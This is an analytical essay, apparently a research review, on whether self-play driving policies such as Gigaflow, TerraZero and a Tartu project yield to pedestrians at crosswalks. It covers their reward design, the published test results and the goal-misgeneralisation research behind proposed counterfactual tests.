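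This reliance on vehicles may not extend to pedestrians, since Tartu's pedestrians never cooperated in training. In the CARLA tests, the Transformer policy had 15 collisions with vehicles and only one with a pedestrian, who appeared on the road so close to the car that it had very little time to react. This is mildly encouraging, but we can't compare the risks without knowing how many pedestrians and vehicles the car met.

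Gigaflow is designed to train a defensive driver that stays safe without others' cooperation, so some of its simulated traffic is unreliable. Up to 5% of agents occasionally do not see other vehicles, which represents inattentive drivers and blind spots. Up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments and then carry on. These agents get no sign that they have been altered, and the drivers around them can't tell in advance who will misbehave. The policy learns to cope with bad driving but not to imitate it, because the training algorithm discards the altered agents' own experience.

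The same policy controls the pedestrian-sized bodies, so these measures presumably apply to them too. A small body that can't see the car resembles a person looking at a phone, and one that stops suddenly resembles a person who hesitates halfway across. The sudden stops are useful practice for a car that would otherwise pass close behind.

A rough calculation suggests that blinding 5% of agents could be enough to discourage a Gigaflow driver from relying on others to move. With the full collision weight and at most 4 points left to earn from goals, a driver at 8 m/s should wait four seconds rather than drive on if the chance of a collision is above about 1.7%. If everyone who can see the car gets out of its way, the risk exceeds that threshold when the affected 5% are blind more than a third of the time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say only that the blindness is occasional.

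In the Tartu example, the same measure would fall just short of the 6% threshold even if the affected agents were blind all the time. Designers therefore can't copy the 5% figure between systems without checking it against the reward and the discount factor. Reward conditioning helps in both systems because some other drivers' collision weights are so low that they have little reason to move.

Sisask and colleagues do not mention blinded or suddenly braking drivers in their training. Their Transformer policy had a collision rate of 2.20% in Waymax, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. Gigaflow's unreliable traffic may explain part of this gap, since many of the Transformer policy's failures involved a braking vehicle. But Gigaflow's network is also about ten times larger and had far more driving experience, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the traffic.

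In Gigaflow's best-known safety result, the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in a simulation with 50 copies of itself, all set to drive cautiously. This result also doesn't settle how much the policy depends on others. The shortest vehicle was 2 metres long, so the simulation had no pedestrian-sized bodies.

### Recognising a pedestrian

A policy can treat pedestrians differently from vehicles only if its input lets it tell them apart. The Tartu and Gigaflow policies receive no label for an object's type, so they are class-blind. The TerraZero policies are class-aware because their input includes a number identifying each nearby road user as a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist.

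In Tartu, the distinction matters because small square objects never gave way in training, while moving vehicles often did. If the policy learned this difference, its caution depends on an object's measurements. A person pushing a bicycle could be as long as a small vehicle, and the perception system could merge two people walking close together into one larger object. The policy might then drive as if they would give way.

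Errors of this kind did not arise in training because Sisask and colleagues assumed perfect observation. They say their policies will need to train with detection noise and hidden objects before they can work in practice.

Gigaflow's policy is also class-blind, but it has less need to recognise pedestrians. The small road users in its simulation follow the same policy as the cars, so size alone is a poor guide to whether a road user will give way. This would probably make the policy similarly cautious towards everyone, adjusting for speed and size, but training gives it no particular reason to leave more room for a person on foot than for a small vehicle moving in the same way.

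A class label makes it easier to learn a distinct way of driving around pedestrians, whatever their size or speed. But the policy can come to depend on the label. If a real perception system labels a pedestrian as a vehicle, the policy may treat them as one even when their size and speed suggest a pedestrian. TerraZero has an optional noise model that perturbs observations and drops some objects, but it is off by default, and Wu and colleagues do not mention training with wrong labels.

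### Road users missing from training

None of the three teams reports how its policy behaves around wheelchair users, scooter riders or dogs. Wu and colleagues name electric scooters among the road users they would like to add. Until someone runs such tests, we can only predict how the policies would behave from their training set-ups.

A person in a wheelchair takes up roughly 1.2 by 0.7 metres, which is longer than a person on foot. The Tartu policy may confuse a powered wheelchair moving briskly over a crosswalk with a small vehicle, because it resembles one more than it resembles the square pedestrians. This risk is greater with a scooter rider at 20 km/h, which is far faster than walking. Bicycle-sized vehicles in training ran on the same policy as the cars, so the policy could have learned that something of this size and speed will brake or steer away.

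Gigaflow's wide range of sizes and speeds should help the policy handle both scooter riders and dogs. A scooter rider is fairly similar to some of the small, fast bodies in its training. A dog is harder because it may be only 30 centimetres wide, while the narrowest body in training was 80 centimetres, and because it can change direction much more abruptly than a body that follows a car's equations of motion.

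A class-aware policy also depends on how each road user is labeled. A wheelchair user fits the pedestrian label, so the planner may treat them as carefully as it treats its scripted crossers. A scooter rider could be labeled a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the choice could change how the car drives. None of TerraZero's three labels suits a dog, and if the perception system leaves out whatever it can't label, the policy will receive no data about the dog.

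The TerraZero planner seems never to have encountered a cyclist in training, but it may have faced some in its tests on nuPlan, whose recordings include them. The planner controlled only vehicles, and the simulator has no script for cyclists. They can appear as background traffic only when the simulator replays recorded journeys, and the team did not use replay for the policies it reports.

Its overall score for avoiding at-fault collisions on nuPlan was 99.02 out of 100, the highest of the planners Wu and colleagues compared. This suggests that cyclists did not cause it widespread trouble, though the score combines all road users, and cyclists may be too rare in the test scenarios to affect it much. A separate score for encounters with cyclists would directly measure how the planner handles an unfamiliar road user, and the team could probably calculate one from its existing test runs.

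The clearest generalisation result in the TerraZero paper concerns roads. A policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training maps included Singapore. The policy observes each lane's direction, so it could adapt by following the lanes. It has no comparable input for an unfamiliar road user. For example, a dog's position, size and speed give the policy very little information about whether the dog is about to run into the road.

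## How often trained policies yield to pedestrians

Of the Gigaflow, TerraZero and Tartu teams, only the Tartu team has counted how often its policy yields at a crosswalk. In its small test, the policy yielded to walking pedestrians between 14% and 85% of the time, depending on what counts as yielding. The other two teams measured collisions and overall driving quality, but a policy can do well on both and still rarely yield to pedestrians.

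### The Tartu crosswalk test

Sisask and colleagues built 64 scenes on their map of Tartu in which a pedestrian waits to cross at a crosswalk. They ran their Transformer policy in each scene and judged by hand what the car did. They then repeated the scenes with the pedestrian walking over the crosswalk along a fixed path. Because of the manual work, they did not test their other policy, which uses a simpler network design called Deep Sets.

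| Pedestrian | What the car did | Share of scenes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Stopped | 39% | 28% to 51% |
| Waiting | Did not stop | 61% | 49% to 72% |
| Walking | Stopped before the crosswalk | 14% | 8% to 25% |
| Walking | Passed behind the pedestrian | 71% | 59% to 81% |
| Walking | Drove across in front of the pedestrian | 15% | 8% to 26% |

The intervals come from the Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate which long-run rates are consistent with a result from a small sample. The formula treats the 64 scenes as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if many of them have similar crosswalks and approaches. The intervals also describe only one policy from one training run, and a second run with the same reward could produce a policy that behaves differently.

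Out of 64 scenes, 39% is 25 scenes and 14% is nine, but no whole number of scenes rounds to 15% or 71%. Ten scenes would be 16%, and 45 or 46 would be 70% or 72%. The three percentages for walking pedestrians would fit 65 scenes, split into 9, 10 and 46. The discrepancy is about one scene, too small to affect the conclusions.

### What counts as yielding

Sisask and colleagues report that the policy yielded to 85% of walking pedestrians. They count both stopping, which the car did in 14% of scenes, and passing behind the pedestrian, which it did in 71%.

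A car that passes behind a pedestrian has yielded if it slowed down to let them clear the lane. But a car can also pass behind someone without adjusting to them, if they have already left its lane when it arrives. The group's stop-line test put the two vehicles on a collision course, but the researchers do not describe any such timing for the crosswalk scenes, so in some of the 71% the car may have arrived too late to need to yield.

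Excluding the scenes in which the car passed behind the pedestrian leaves about 19. The car stopped in roughly half of these and drove across in front of the pedestrian in the rest. With so few scenes, the long-run share of stops could be anywhere from 27% to 68%. The car's speed on approach would help show which of the excluded scenes involved yielding, since slowing down for the pedestrian is a way of yielding.

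The car stopped for 25 waiting pedestrians but only nine walking ones, although the traffic rule is the same for both. Even if the car never stopped in both versions of a scene, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A likely reason for the difference is that the car can pass behind a walking pedestrian with little delay, whereas a person at the kerb might step out at any moment.

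Some of the stops may have had nothing to do with the pedestrian. In CARLA, the policy sometimes stopped in the middle of a tight turn even though it had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues do not report how often the car stops at the same crosswalks when nobody is there.

### Why few collisions can hide many failures to yield

Sisask and colleagues report no collisions in the crosswalk tests, but the car failed to yield in nearly 40% of the 128 runs. It failed to stop for about 39 waiting pedestrians and drove across in front of nine or ten walking ones.

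The group's CARLA results also show that a pedestrian collision count reveals little about how well a policy drives. Tartu's Transformer policy had one pedestrian collision over three runs of every route in three benchmarks. That collision was on the Longest6 benchmark, where its rate was 0.01 pedestrian collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.02 for Gigaflow. Both policies had a rate of 0.00 on the other two benchmarks. But on CARLA's overall driving score, which combines route completion with infractions, the Tartu policy scored 29, 17 and 23 out of 100 on the three benchmarks, while Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92.

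Pedestrian collisions are rare partly because people avoid them. Suppose one pedestrian in a hundred steps out in front of an approaching car, and the car brakes in time for nine out of ten of those who do. The car then hits one person per thousand encounters, even if it never stops for the 990 who wait at the kerb. Collision statistics don't show that those 990 people had to wait.

CARLA scenarios in which pedestrians dart into the road test how quickly a policy reacts in an emergency, not whether it would yield the right of way by slowing down for someone in plain view at a crosswalk.

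### The stop-sign review

Counts of rule violations can make a policy look less considerate than it is. CARLA records a stop-sign violation even when the car has nobody to give way to, which was true of 62% of the 117 violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed.

Another vehicle was relevant in the other 44 or so recordings. The car yielded in about 28 of those (nearly two-thirds), although it stopped in the wrong place. Its true rate of yielding at stop signs is probably higher, because the review excluded every correct stop.

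The remaining 16 or so cases were dangerous but rarely ended in a crash. Only two of the Transformer policy's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop. If the recordings show the same policy, at least 14 of the 16 cases ended without contact. The stop-line test in Tartu produced no collisions, although the wrong driver gave way in 59% of the scenes.

A car that stops only to avoid collisions often does no harm when it runs a stop sign, because the junction is empty. This was the case in 62% of the stop-sign violations. At a crosswalk, a car has to yield only when a pedestrian is there, so failing to yield always affects someone. All 64 crosswalk scenes had a pedestrian.

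### Gigaflow's collisions with pedestrians

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not report a crosswalk yielding rate for Gigaflow, but they reviewed each of its 15 collisions on nuPlan. In four, a pedestrian walked into the car. Nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or an invalid starting position, such as another road user appearing inside the car. The other two happened because other vehicles ran red lights.

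In Waymax, Gigaflow had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. About 78 of these scenarios began with the car already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian. The team judged that only five of the 187 collisions were both avoidable and the policy's fault. The team was judging its own system, but it published videos of every infraction, so others can check its judgements.

Benchmark recordings are a poor basis for counting collisions with pedestrians. In the Waymo data used in a related realism test, about 30% of recorded pedestrians register as being in a collision, compared with less than 1% of vehicles. These are recordings of real people, so most of these apparent collisions probably come from people walking close together or from errors in their measured positions.

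The low number of avoidable collisions is good evidence that Gigaflow rarely hits pedestrians in ordinary traffic, but much weaker evidence that it yields to them. Pedestrians in nuPlan repeat their recorded movements, so someone who crossed after the original driver stopped for them will cross again even if the policy doesn't stop. A policy that reaches the crosswalk early can avoid a collision by driving past in front of them.

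The nuPlan score has no component for yielding. It combines at-fault collisions, time to collision, speed, comfort, progress, driving direction and staying on the drivable area. The time-to-collision component comes closest because it penalises near misses. But Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that the score strongly rewards forward progress and ignores red-light violations. A policy that waits for pedestrians could therefore score lower than one that drives past them at a safe distance.

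### TerraZero and CaRL

Wu and colleagues tested TerraZero's planner on InterPlan, a benchmark that rewrites nuPlan scenes into rare and difficult situations. The benchmark's eight kinds of scene include jaywalking pedestrians, construction zones, accident sites and various types of overtaking and lane changing. The planner scored 70.87 out of 100 on the official set of 80 scenes, and the next-best system scored 63.66.

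The researchers do not give a separate score for the jaywalking scenes, and readers can infer little about it from the overall score. If the 80 scenes are evenly divided, ten involve jaywalkers. The planner could then have reached 70.87 by scoring zero on all ten and averaging 81 on the rest, or by scoring 100 on all ten and averaging 67 on the rest.

On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes, the planner scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but 67.1 for progress along its route. Wu and colleagues conclude that progress limits its overall score more than safety does. Low progress could mean that the planner waits for other road users or that it gets stuck behind obstacles. The progress score doesn't distinguish between the two, but counting how often the planner yields would.

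The closest thing to direct evidence of yielding is a set of four illustrated episodes. In one, the planner yields to a jaywalker in Las Vegas "rather than colliding", which shows that it can give way to a person on the road. But this is a single episode that the researchers selected, and someone who crosses in the middle of a block may not have priority, so it is better evidence of collision avoidance than of right-of-way yielding. Another episode shows a crosswalk in Pittsburgh. Wu and colleagues write that the planner respects the "crosswalk geometry" there, which leaves open whether it would stop for someone waiting at the kerb.

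CaRL is another driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues presented it in their 2025 paper *Learning Scalable Planning Policies with Simple Rewards*. Wu and colleagues include CaRL in their comparison on val14, a standard selection of nuPlan scenarios.

| Policy | Overall score | No at-fault collisions | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero planner | 94.19 | 99.02 | 95.62 | 92.91 |
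| Gigaflow | 93.8 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| CaRL | 90.60 | 97.05 | 92.31 | 91.30 |

All three policies avoid at-fault collisions in nearly every scenario. The collision scores combine every kind of road user, so they don't show which policy is best around pedestrians, and a policy with a high score could yield often or rarely at crosswalks.

The newer *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together but gives each type its own way of moving, reward and method of choosing destinations. Its pedestrians should therefore behave more like people on foot than Gigaflow's pedestrian-sized drivers do. A crosswalk test in *SHRED* could properly measure how often cars yield to pedestrians who have their own destinations and can choose to wait.

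### Would a larger policy yield more often?

Sisask and colleagues suggest improving their policy with more scale, meaning a larger network and longer training, and with more explicit guidance. The evidence that scale helps comes from other driving skills. Nobody has run a policy like Gigaflow's at the Tartu crosswalks, so we don't know whether it would do better there.

Gigaflow's driving network has 3 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which makes it about five times as large as the Tartu Transformer, with 638,000. Gigaflow's total is about 6 million because it includes a second network of the same size that estimates future reward. The Tartu network does both jobs. TerraZero's planner also does both, and its 3.5 million parameters make it between five and six times as large as the Tartu network.

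Sisask and colleagues tried larger networks and found that size made little difference to capability. This counts against model size as the main explanation, but not decisively, because the experiments were preliminary and a larger network may need longer training before its advantage appears. They also do not report comparing the networks at crosswalks.

The difference in training is much greater. The Tartu Transformer trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with about 9,500 years for Gigaflow. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tracked Gigaflow's progress in a scene where several lanes merge into one. After about 48 years, cars could merge, but those in the far lane usually failed. After 95 years, the far-lane cars sometimes succeeded, and after 950 years all the cars merged reliably. By this measure, the Transformer's training ended at a stage when Gigaflow was still unreliable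 at merging.

Driving among pedestrians may also take a long time to learn. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list driving on crowded roads shared with pedestrians among Gigaflow's complex skills, and they say that many of these skills appeared only after 950 to 9,500 years of simulated driving. But they describe getting through a crowd safely, which does not require the car to respect anyone's right of way.

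The Tartu group's own Deep Sets policy had 630 years of experience, eleven times as much as the Transformer, but it collided with pedestrians more often on Longest6, at 0.06 collisions per kilometre compared with 0.01. This shows that experience alone can't make up for other differences between policies, but not that experience is useless, because the two networks have different designs.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* provides more general evidence that longer training helps. Its policies, which drive from camera-like images, improved in overall driving performance in proportion to the amount of self-play, but that measure doesn't separate yielding from other skills. The policies also learned by copying a teacher policy already trained with reinforcement learning, so more training should bring them closer to the teacher's behavior, including any failure to yield.

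Longer training helps a policy collect more of the same reward. If that reward favours driving past pedestrians who are waiting safely at the kerb, as it often seems to under the waiting inequality, a better-trained policy might stop for fewer than 39% of them, though it would probably also have fewer collisions.

### Map and reward

The choice of map helps to explain the CARLA results, but it is unlikely to explain the failures to yield in the crosswalk test. Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps, while the Tartu policies had never encountered CARLA roads before the benchmark. Sisask and colleagues think this is why their policy got stuck in tight turns there. The crosswalk test used the map of Tartu on which the policy had trained. That map has 436 km of lanes, compared with 136 km across Gigaflow's eight original maps.

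The reward explains the behaviour better than the other candidate explanations, because it favours both passing behind walking pedestrians and ignoring stop signs at empty junctions. It does not as easily explain why the car stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians.

Another of the group's tests makes it less likely that a lack of ability is the main cause. In 128 scenes, the car started in the wrong lane for its next turn and had to change lanes first, and the policy failed only once. The reward has no term for turn lanes, but turning from the wrong one means cutting across other traffic and risking a collision. The same small network, with the same 57 years of experience, can therefore follow a traffic convention almost perfectly when doing so happens to increase its reward.

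Stop signs might have separated the effects of reward and scale more cleanly, but the Gigaflow paper is inconsistent about whether the policy trained with a stop-sign penalty. The Transformer's violation rates on the three CARLA benchmarks were 0.73, 2.13 and 0.64 per kilometre, while Gigaflow's were 0.00, 0.00 and 0.03. If there was a penalty, it is the simplest explanation for Gigaflow's lower rates. Otherwise, something other than an explicit incentive taught Gigaflow to stop, and scale would be a strong candidate.

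As a direct test, researchers could train the Tartu network for much longer with the same reward, separately train it for the original time with an added term for yielding, and run both policies through the same crosswalk scenes. Longer training should make the car stop for more waiting pedestrians if inexperience is the main problem, but only the added term should have much effect if the main problem is the reward. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 39% to 49%, researchers would need nearly 400 independent scenes for each policy, which is more than the original test used.

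## Tests that separate principled from accidental yielding

The Tartu policy stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians, but we can't tell from that rate what made it stop. The car may have responded to the person, the crosswalk lines or a bend just beyond the crosswalk. These often occur together, so more scenes of the same kind would not separate their effects.

Researchers can separate principled from accidental yielding by running a scene twice with one feature changed. They keep the map, the starting positions, the reward weights and everyone else's movements the same, so any difference in the car's behaviour comes from the changed feature or from chance. If the car stops beside a waiting person, and stops again after the researchers remove that person, it was responding to something else.

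Yielding is principled if it depends on the pedestrian's presence, path and right of way, and persists when incidental features change. It is accidental if it depends on something that happened to accompany pedestrians in training. A good set of tests therefore includes some changes that should alter the car's behaviour and some that shouldn't, because a car that didn't respond to pedestrians at all could pass every test of the second kind.

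Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested Gigaflow in this way with vehicles. A scripted car nearby either kept a constant speed or did something unexpected, such as stopping in the road, and the policy changed lanes or passed it as needed. They also varied the size of the policy's own vehicle, and a compact one made a U-turn where a larger one made a three-point turn. They did not publish a matched pair for a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

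### The hidden stop lines

The best template for a crosswalk test is the second half of the stop-line test by Sisask and colleagues. In the first half, the two cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way to the side-road car, which was behind a stop line, in 59% of the 63 scenes.

The team then hid the stop lines from the policy and ran the scenes again. In 62 of the 63 scenes, the same car gave way as before. In the other, the side-road car went first when the line was visible and gave way when the line was hidden. If the lines had been prompting side-road cars to wait, hiding them should have made those cars wait less often.

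Sisask and colleagues conclude only that the tests provide no evidence that the policy uses the stop lines, and the data don't support a stronger claim. One change in 63 is 1.6%, but the 95% interval reaches 8.5%, so the line could still determine who goes first in about one in twelve scenes of this kind.

The result also covers only which car went first, and a car might brake earlier when it sees a line but still go second. Because the two cars were on a collision course, each had a strong incentive to react to the other. A line might matter more when the other car is further away.

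The test does count against right-of-way yielding. Some junctions in Tartu have no stop or yield lines, and drivers there give way to traffic from the right. Hiding the line should reverse who has priority when the side road joins from the main-road car's right. A policy that followed the rules would have changed its behaviour in those scenes, and the results would show the change unless there were very few such scenes.

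Chance variation might explain the single change, so a repeat of the test could run the unchanged scenes several times to see how often the outcome varies. The policy also observes only the 200 nearest road elements, so deleting a line may bring another element into its input. Moving the line somewhere irrelevant nearby would avoid this.

### When the wrong cue works in training

A policy can learn an accidental cue if following it earns as much reward in training as following the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this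 goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

The training levels ended in a wall, so the agent could have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. The researchers therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time passed through and kept going right. This was a good test because the agent would behave differently under the two explanations.

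Varied training can prevent the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Tartu's training had some of this variety, since its pedestrians also crossed away from crosswalks.

But having the right information in training is not always enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields for protection. The training episodes were so short that monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone, even though it had earned reward in training for apples and never for shields.

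*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps to explain why random variation can fail. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so a policy loses little by doing badly in rare situations where the accidental cue and the real goal conflict. The paper recommends minimising the largest expected regret instead, where regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns in an environment and the most it could have earned there. Doing badly in those situations then matters even though they are rare. In grid-world experiments, agents trained with ordinary randomisation still misgeneralised, while regret-based methods were more robust. Gigaflow and the Tartu project use ordinary randomisation, so their policies still need testing.

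Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a faulty reward, and the distinction affects what designers should fix. A car that drives past someone waiting safely at the kerb loses nothing under the Tartu reward, so the reward is at fault. But if the collision penalty covers pedestrians and the car hits someone mid-block because it has learned to brake only at crosswalks, the reward is correct for that case and the policy has learned the wrong cue. More varied training scenes could correct the cue, but they wouldn't make the car more likely to stop for the person at the kerb.

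A changed scene can also make a policy fail for reasons unrelated to its goal. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and lost reward. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first result is evidence about the agent's goal. Crosswalk tests need to distinguish these two kinds of failure, because a car that stops somewhere odd in an altered scene may be unable to drive there.

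### Removing road users from recorded scenes

Most studies that remove road users from a scene have used models trained on recorded driving. For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people watch each recording in a large set from Waymo's self-driving cars and mark every road user that could have influenced the car. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it, and on average only 13% of road users did.

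The team then deleted all the others and gave the scenes to models that predict where the car will go. The prediction error changed by an average of 25% to 38%, depending on the model, though an ideal model's predictions would have stayed the same.

As a check, the researchers also deleted the relevant road users. This changed the error by an average of 0.145 metres, only slightly more than the 0.131 metres from deleting all the irrelevant ones. But scenes contain many more irrelevant road users, and when the researchers deleted equal numbers of each, deleting the irrelevant ones changed the error by only 0.051 metres. Part of the 0.131-metre change may therefore come from emptying the scene, which creates traffic unlike the training data. For the same reason, a crosswalk test should remove one pedestrian and leave the rest of the traffic unchanged.

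In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) updated the method for models that plan the car's path. They removed road users one at a time from the input to a trained planner's final stage, and used distance, speed and direction to judge which ones could physically affect the car. On average, removing a relevant road user moved the plan 9.5 times as far as removing an irrelevant one. In some scenes, though, an irrelevant road user had as much influence as a relevant one, so a good average does not rule out accidental behaviour in particular scenes.

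Guo and colleagues also warn about tests that a system passes by construction. They considered checking a repaired planner by deleting irrelevant road users and seeing whether the plan changed. But the repair already hid those road users from the planner, so deleting them could not change the plan, and the planner always got a perfect score.

The closest thing to a crosswalk test uses real camera images. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed a pedestrian from each image and compared the paths that a policy planned with and without the person. They tested six policies on 246 scenes, at the car's recorded speed and two higher speeds. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of them. When the pedestrian was visible, the policy avoided them in only 15 of those cases (1.9%), where avoidance meant that the path moved by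 at least half a metre and left at least half a metre more room.

These results don't transfer directly to self-play, because the six policies learned from driving datasets and the test examined a single 2.5-second plan, which gave them no chance to react later. The test's controls are more useful here than its results. Yang and colleagues also changed the lighting, which should not affect the route, and found that this moved the plans more on average than removing the pedestrian did. They checked how far each policy planned to drive, because one policy covered only half the distance of the human driver and could avoid pedestrians by going slowly. They also pasted editing patches onto empty road to measure the effect of the editing itself.

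Self-play simulators make such tests easier. They represent a pedestrian as a few numbers, so researchers can remove the pedestrian without the traces that editing an image can leave.

### Tests for the crosswalk

The simplest missing test is to remove the pedestrian from the 64 Tartu scenes. If the car still stops at an empty crosswalk, the crosswalk or the road layout is causing the stop. The number of such stops would show how much of the 39% depended on pedestrians.

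A test that hides the crosswalk but keeps the pedestrian is harder to interpret. Pedestrians have priority at a marked crosswalk but often not elsewhere, so a car that respects priority may stop less often when the lines disappear. But a car that only avoids collisions may also stop less often for a waiting person, if people in training stepped out more often at crosswalks. Using a person who is already walking across the road makes the test clearer, because the risk of hitting them is the same with or without the lines.

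Replacing the pedestrian with a box of the same size and speed would be uninformative for the Tartu policy, because its input has no class labels and it can't distinguish the two. TerraZero's planner does receive labels, so the same test would show how much the "pedestrian" label affects its behavior.

Researchers can test a class-blind policy by lengthening the box in small steps while keeping its path and speed fixed. Each step changes the collision risk only slightly, so a sudden drop in yielding at a certain length would suggest that the policy had learned to treat longer objects as vehicles that get out of the way.

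A test can also set size against speed. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. A driving test could use a pedestrian-sized box moving at cycling speed and a bicycle-sized box moving at walking speed, both timed to reach the car's lane at the same moment. If the car gives way only to the small box, size is the stronger cue.

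Varying the pedestrian's distance from the car's lane separates collision avoidance from right-of-way yielding. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk on a four-lane road, and the car is in the furthest lane. At 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian needs 7.5 seconds to cross the first three lanes. A car 32 metres away at 8 m/s will reach the crosswalk in four seconds and clear it almost three seconds before the pedestrian arrives. A car that only avoids collisions should drive on, while one that yields the right of way should let the pedestrian go first, since it has ample room to stop.

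A pedestrian who hesitates tests whether the car relies on people walking steadily, as it might after training with fixed paths. The pedestrian must halt far enough away for the car to stop. A Tartu car travelling at 8 m/s needs at least 8 metres to stop, so it can't stop for someone who halts in its lane 6 metres ahead. If the person halts 15 metres ahead, the car can wait half a second before braking and still stop in time.

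To test whether the car is responding to a junction or a bend, researchers could move the pedestrian and the crosswalk together to a straight stretch of road. They could also replace the pedestrian with a type of road user absent from training, such as a wheelchair user, moving along the same path at the same speed.

| Change | Accidental behaviour | Collision avoidance | Right-of-way yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
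| Remove the pedestrian | Still stops if the crosswalk or layout is the cue | Drives on | Drives on |
| Hide the crosswalk while the pedestrian is walking | Yields less if the lines are the cue | No change | Avoids contact, but may go first more often |
| Replace the pedestrian with an identical box | Yields less if the label is the cue | No change | Avoids contact, but may not give priority |
| Lengthen the box | Sudden change at a certain length | Little change | Little change |
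| Leave time to pass safely in front | Still stops if the lines are the cue | Drives on | Lets the pedestrian go first |
| Make the pedestrian hesitate | Brakes late if steady walking is the cue | Avoids contact | Waits |
| Move the crosswalk mid-block | Yields less if the junction is the cue | No change | No change |
| Use a wheelchair user | Yields less if familiar size is the cue | Little change | No change |
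| Lower the collision weight | Depends on which reward term taught the cue | Yields less | Persists only if another term rewards it |

### Lowering the collision weight

Reward conditioning lets researchers lower the Tartu policy's collision weight and run the same network through the same crosswalk scenes, without training a new policy. Similarly, when Cusumano-Towner and colleagues lowered Gigaflow's sensitivity to red lights, the policy became more likely to run them.

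If the collision penalty causes the yielding, it should largely disappear when the penalty's weight is low, since drivers in the earlier worked example then had little or no reason to wait. If the car stopped for 25 waiting pedestrians at full weight and still stopped for 24 at zero weight, the penalty would be a poor explanation for the yielding.

The same method can test the rival explanations. Researchers could keep the collision weight at its maximum and lower the comfort weight to see whether the car was slowing for a bend. They could do the same with the lane weights. These runs would take little compute, but someone would still have to judge the results or write a program to do so.

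Weights just below and just above 0.5 are worth comparing, because a collision ends the drive only above 0.5. With the discount factor assumed in the worked example, the threshold for waiting falls from 14% to 10%, so the car should behave much the same at both weights. With Gigaflow's discount factor, the threshold would fall from about 22% to about 1%. A large difference in yielding would therefore suggest that distant rewards strongly influence the policy. However, the network may smooth out the jump because it receives the weight as a continuous number.

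Lowering the weight shows which reward term supports the yielding, but not which part of the scene triggers it. A car that brakes for crosswalk lines because they were associated with collisions in training would also stop braking when the weight is low. Lowering the weight also can't show whether the Tartu penalty covers pedestrians, since caution learned from vehicles could fade in the same way. To find out, the team only needs to drive a simulated car into a pedestrian and check the reward.

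### How many scenes are enough?

Matched pairs make small tests more informative. Suppose the car stops in 25 of 64 scenes, and when the crosswalk is hidden, it no longer stops in nine of those but does stop in one of the others. If hiding the crosswalk had no effect, each of these ten changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would then be 22 in 1,024, or about 0.02.

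Ignoring the pairing leaves only a fall from 25 stops to 17, with 64 scenes in each group. A standard comparison of those counts gives a p-value of about 0.13, which is weak evidence of any effect. The pairing helps because it removes differences between scenes, such as how sharply the road bends.

At least six scenes have to change, all in the same direction, before the p-value falls below 0.05. Only one scene changed in the stop-line test, so the test couldn't show a direction. It is still useful because it sets an upper limit on how often the lines matter.

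Running more tests raises the chance of at least one false positive, which reaches 37% with nine independent tests at a threshold of 0.05. Dividing the threshold by nine lowers it to 0.0056, which a 10 to 0 split would still meet but a 9 to 1 split would not. Researchers can also write down their predictions before running the tests, as Yang and colleagues did when they checked whether their findings carried over to driving on the other side of the road.

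Even if a car yields correctly in all 64 scenes, its true failure rate could be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a car that met 50 pedestrians a day would fail about twice a day. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 scenes without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The scenes also have to be reasonably independent, so 3,000 small variations of one crosswalk would not be enough.

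The number of scenes a test needs depends on the question. Yang and colleagues needed no more than 14 images to show how their policies responded to lighting, but hundreds to measure whether seeing a pedestrian made the plan safer. Recording the car's speed and its smallest distance from the pedestrian would help, because continuous measurements can show a change even when the yes-or-no result stays the same.

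### Can a finite set of tests establish a principle?

A car could pass any number of tests and still rely on some accidental cue that nobody thought to change. Shah and colleagues accept that it is very difficult to anticipate every relevant kind of variation. They also discuss the objection that the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about the limits of learning from examples, rules out a guarantee of complete robustness.

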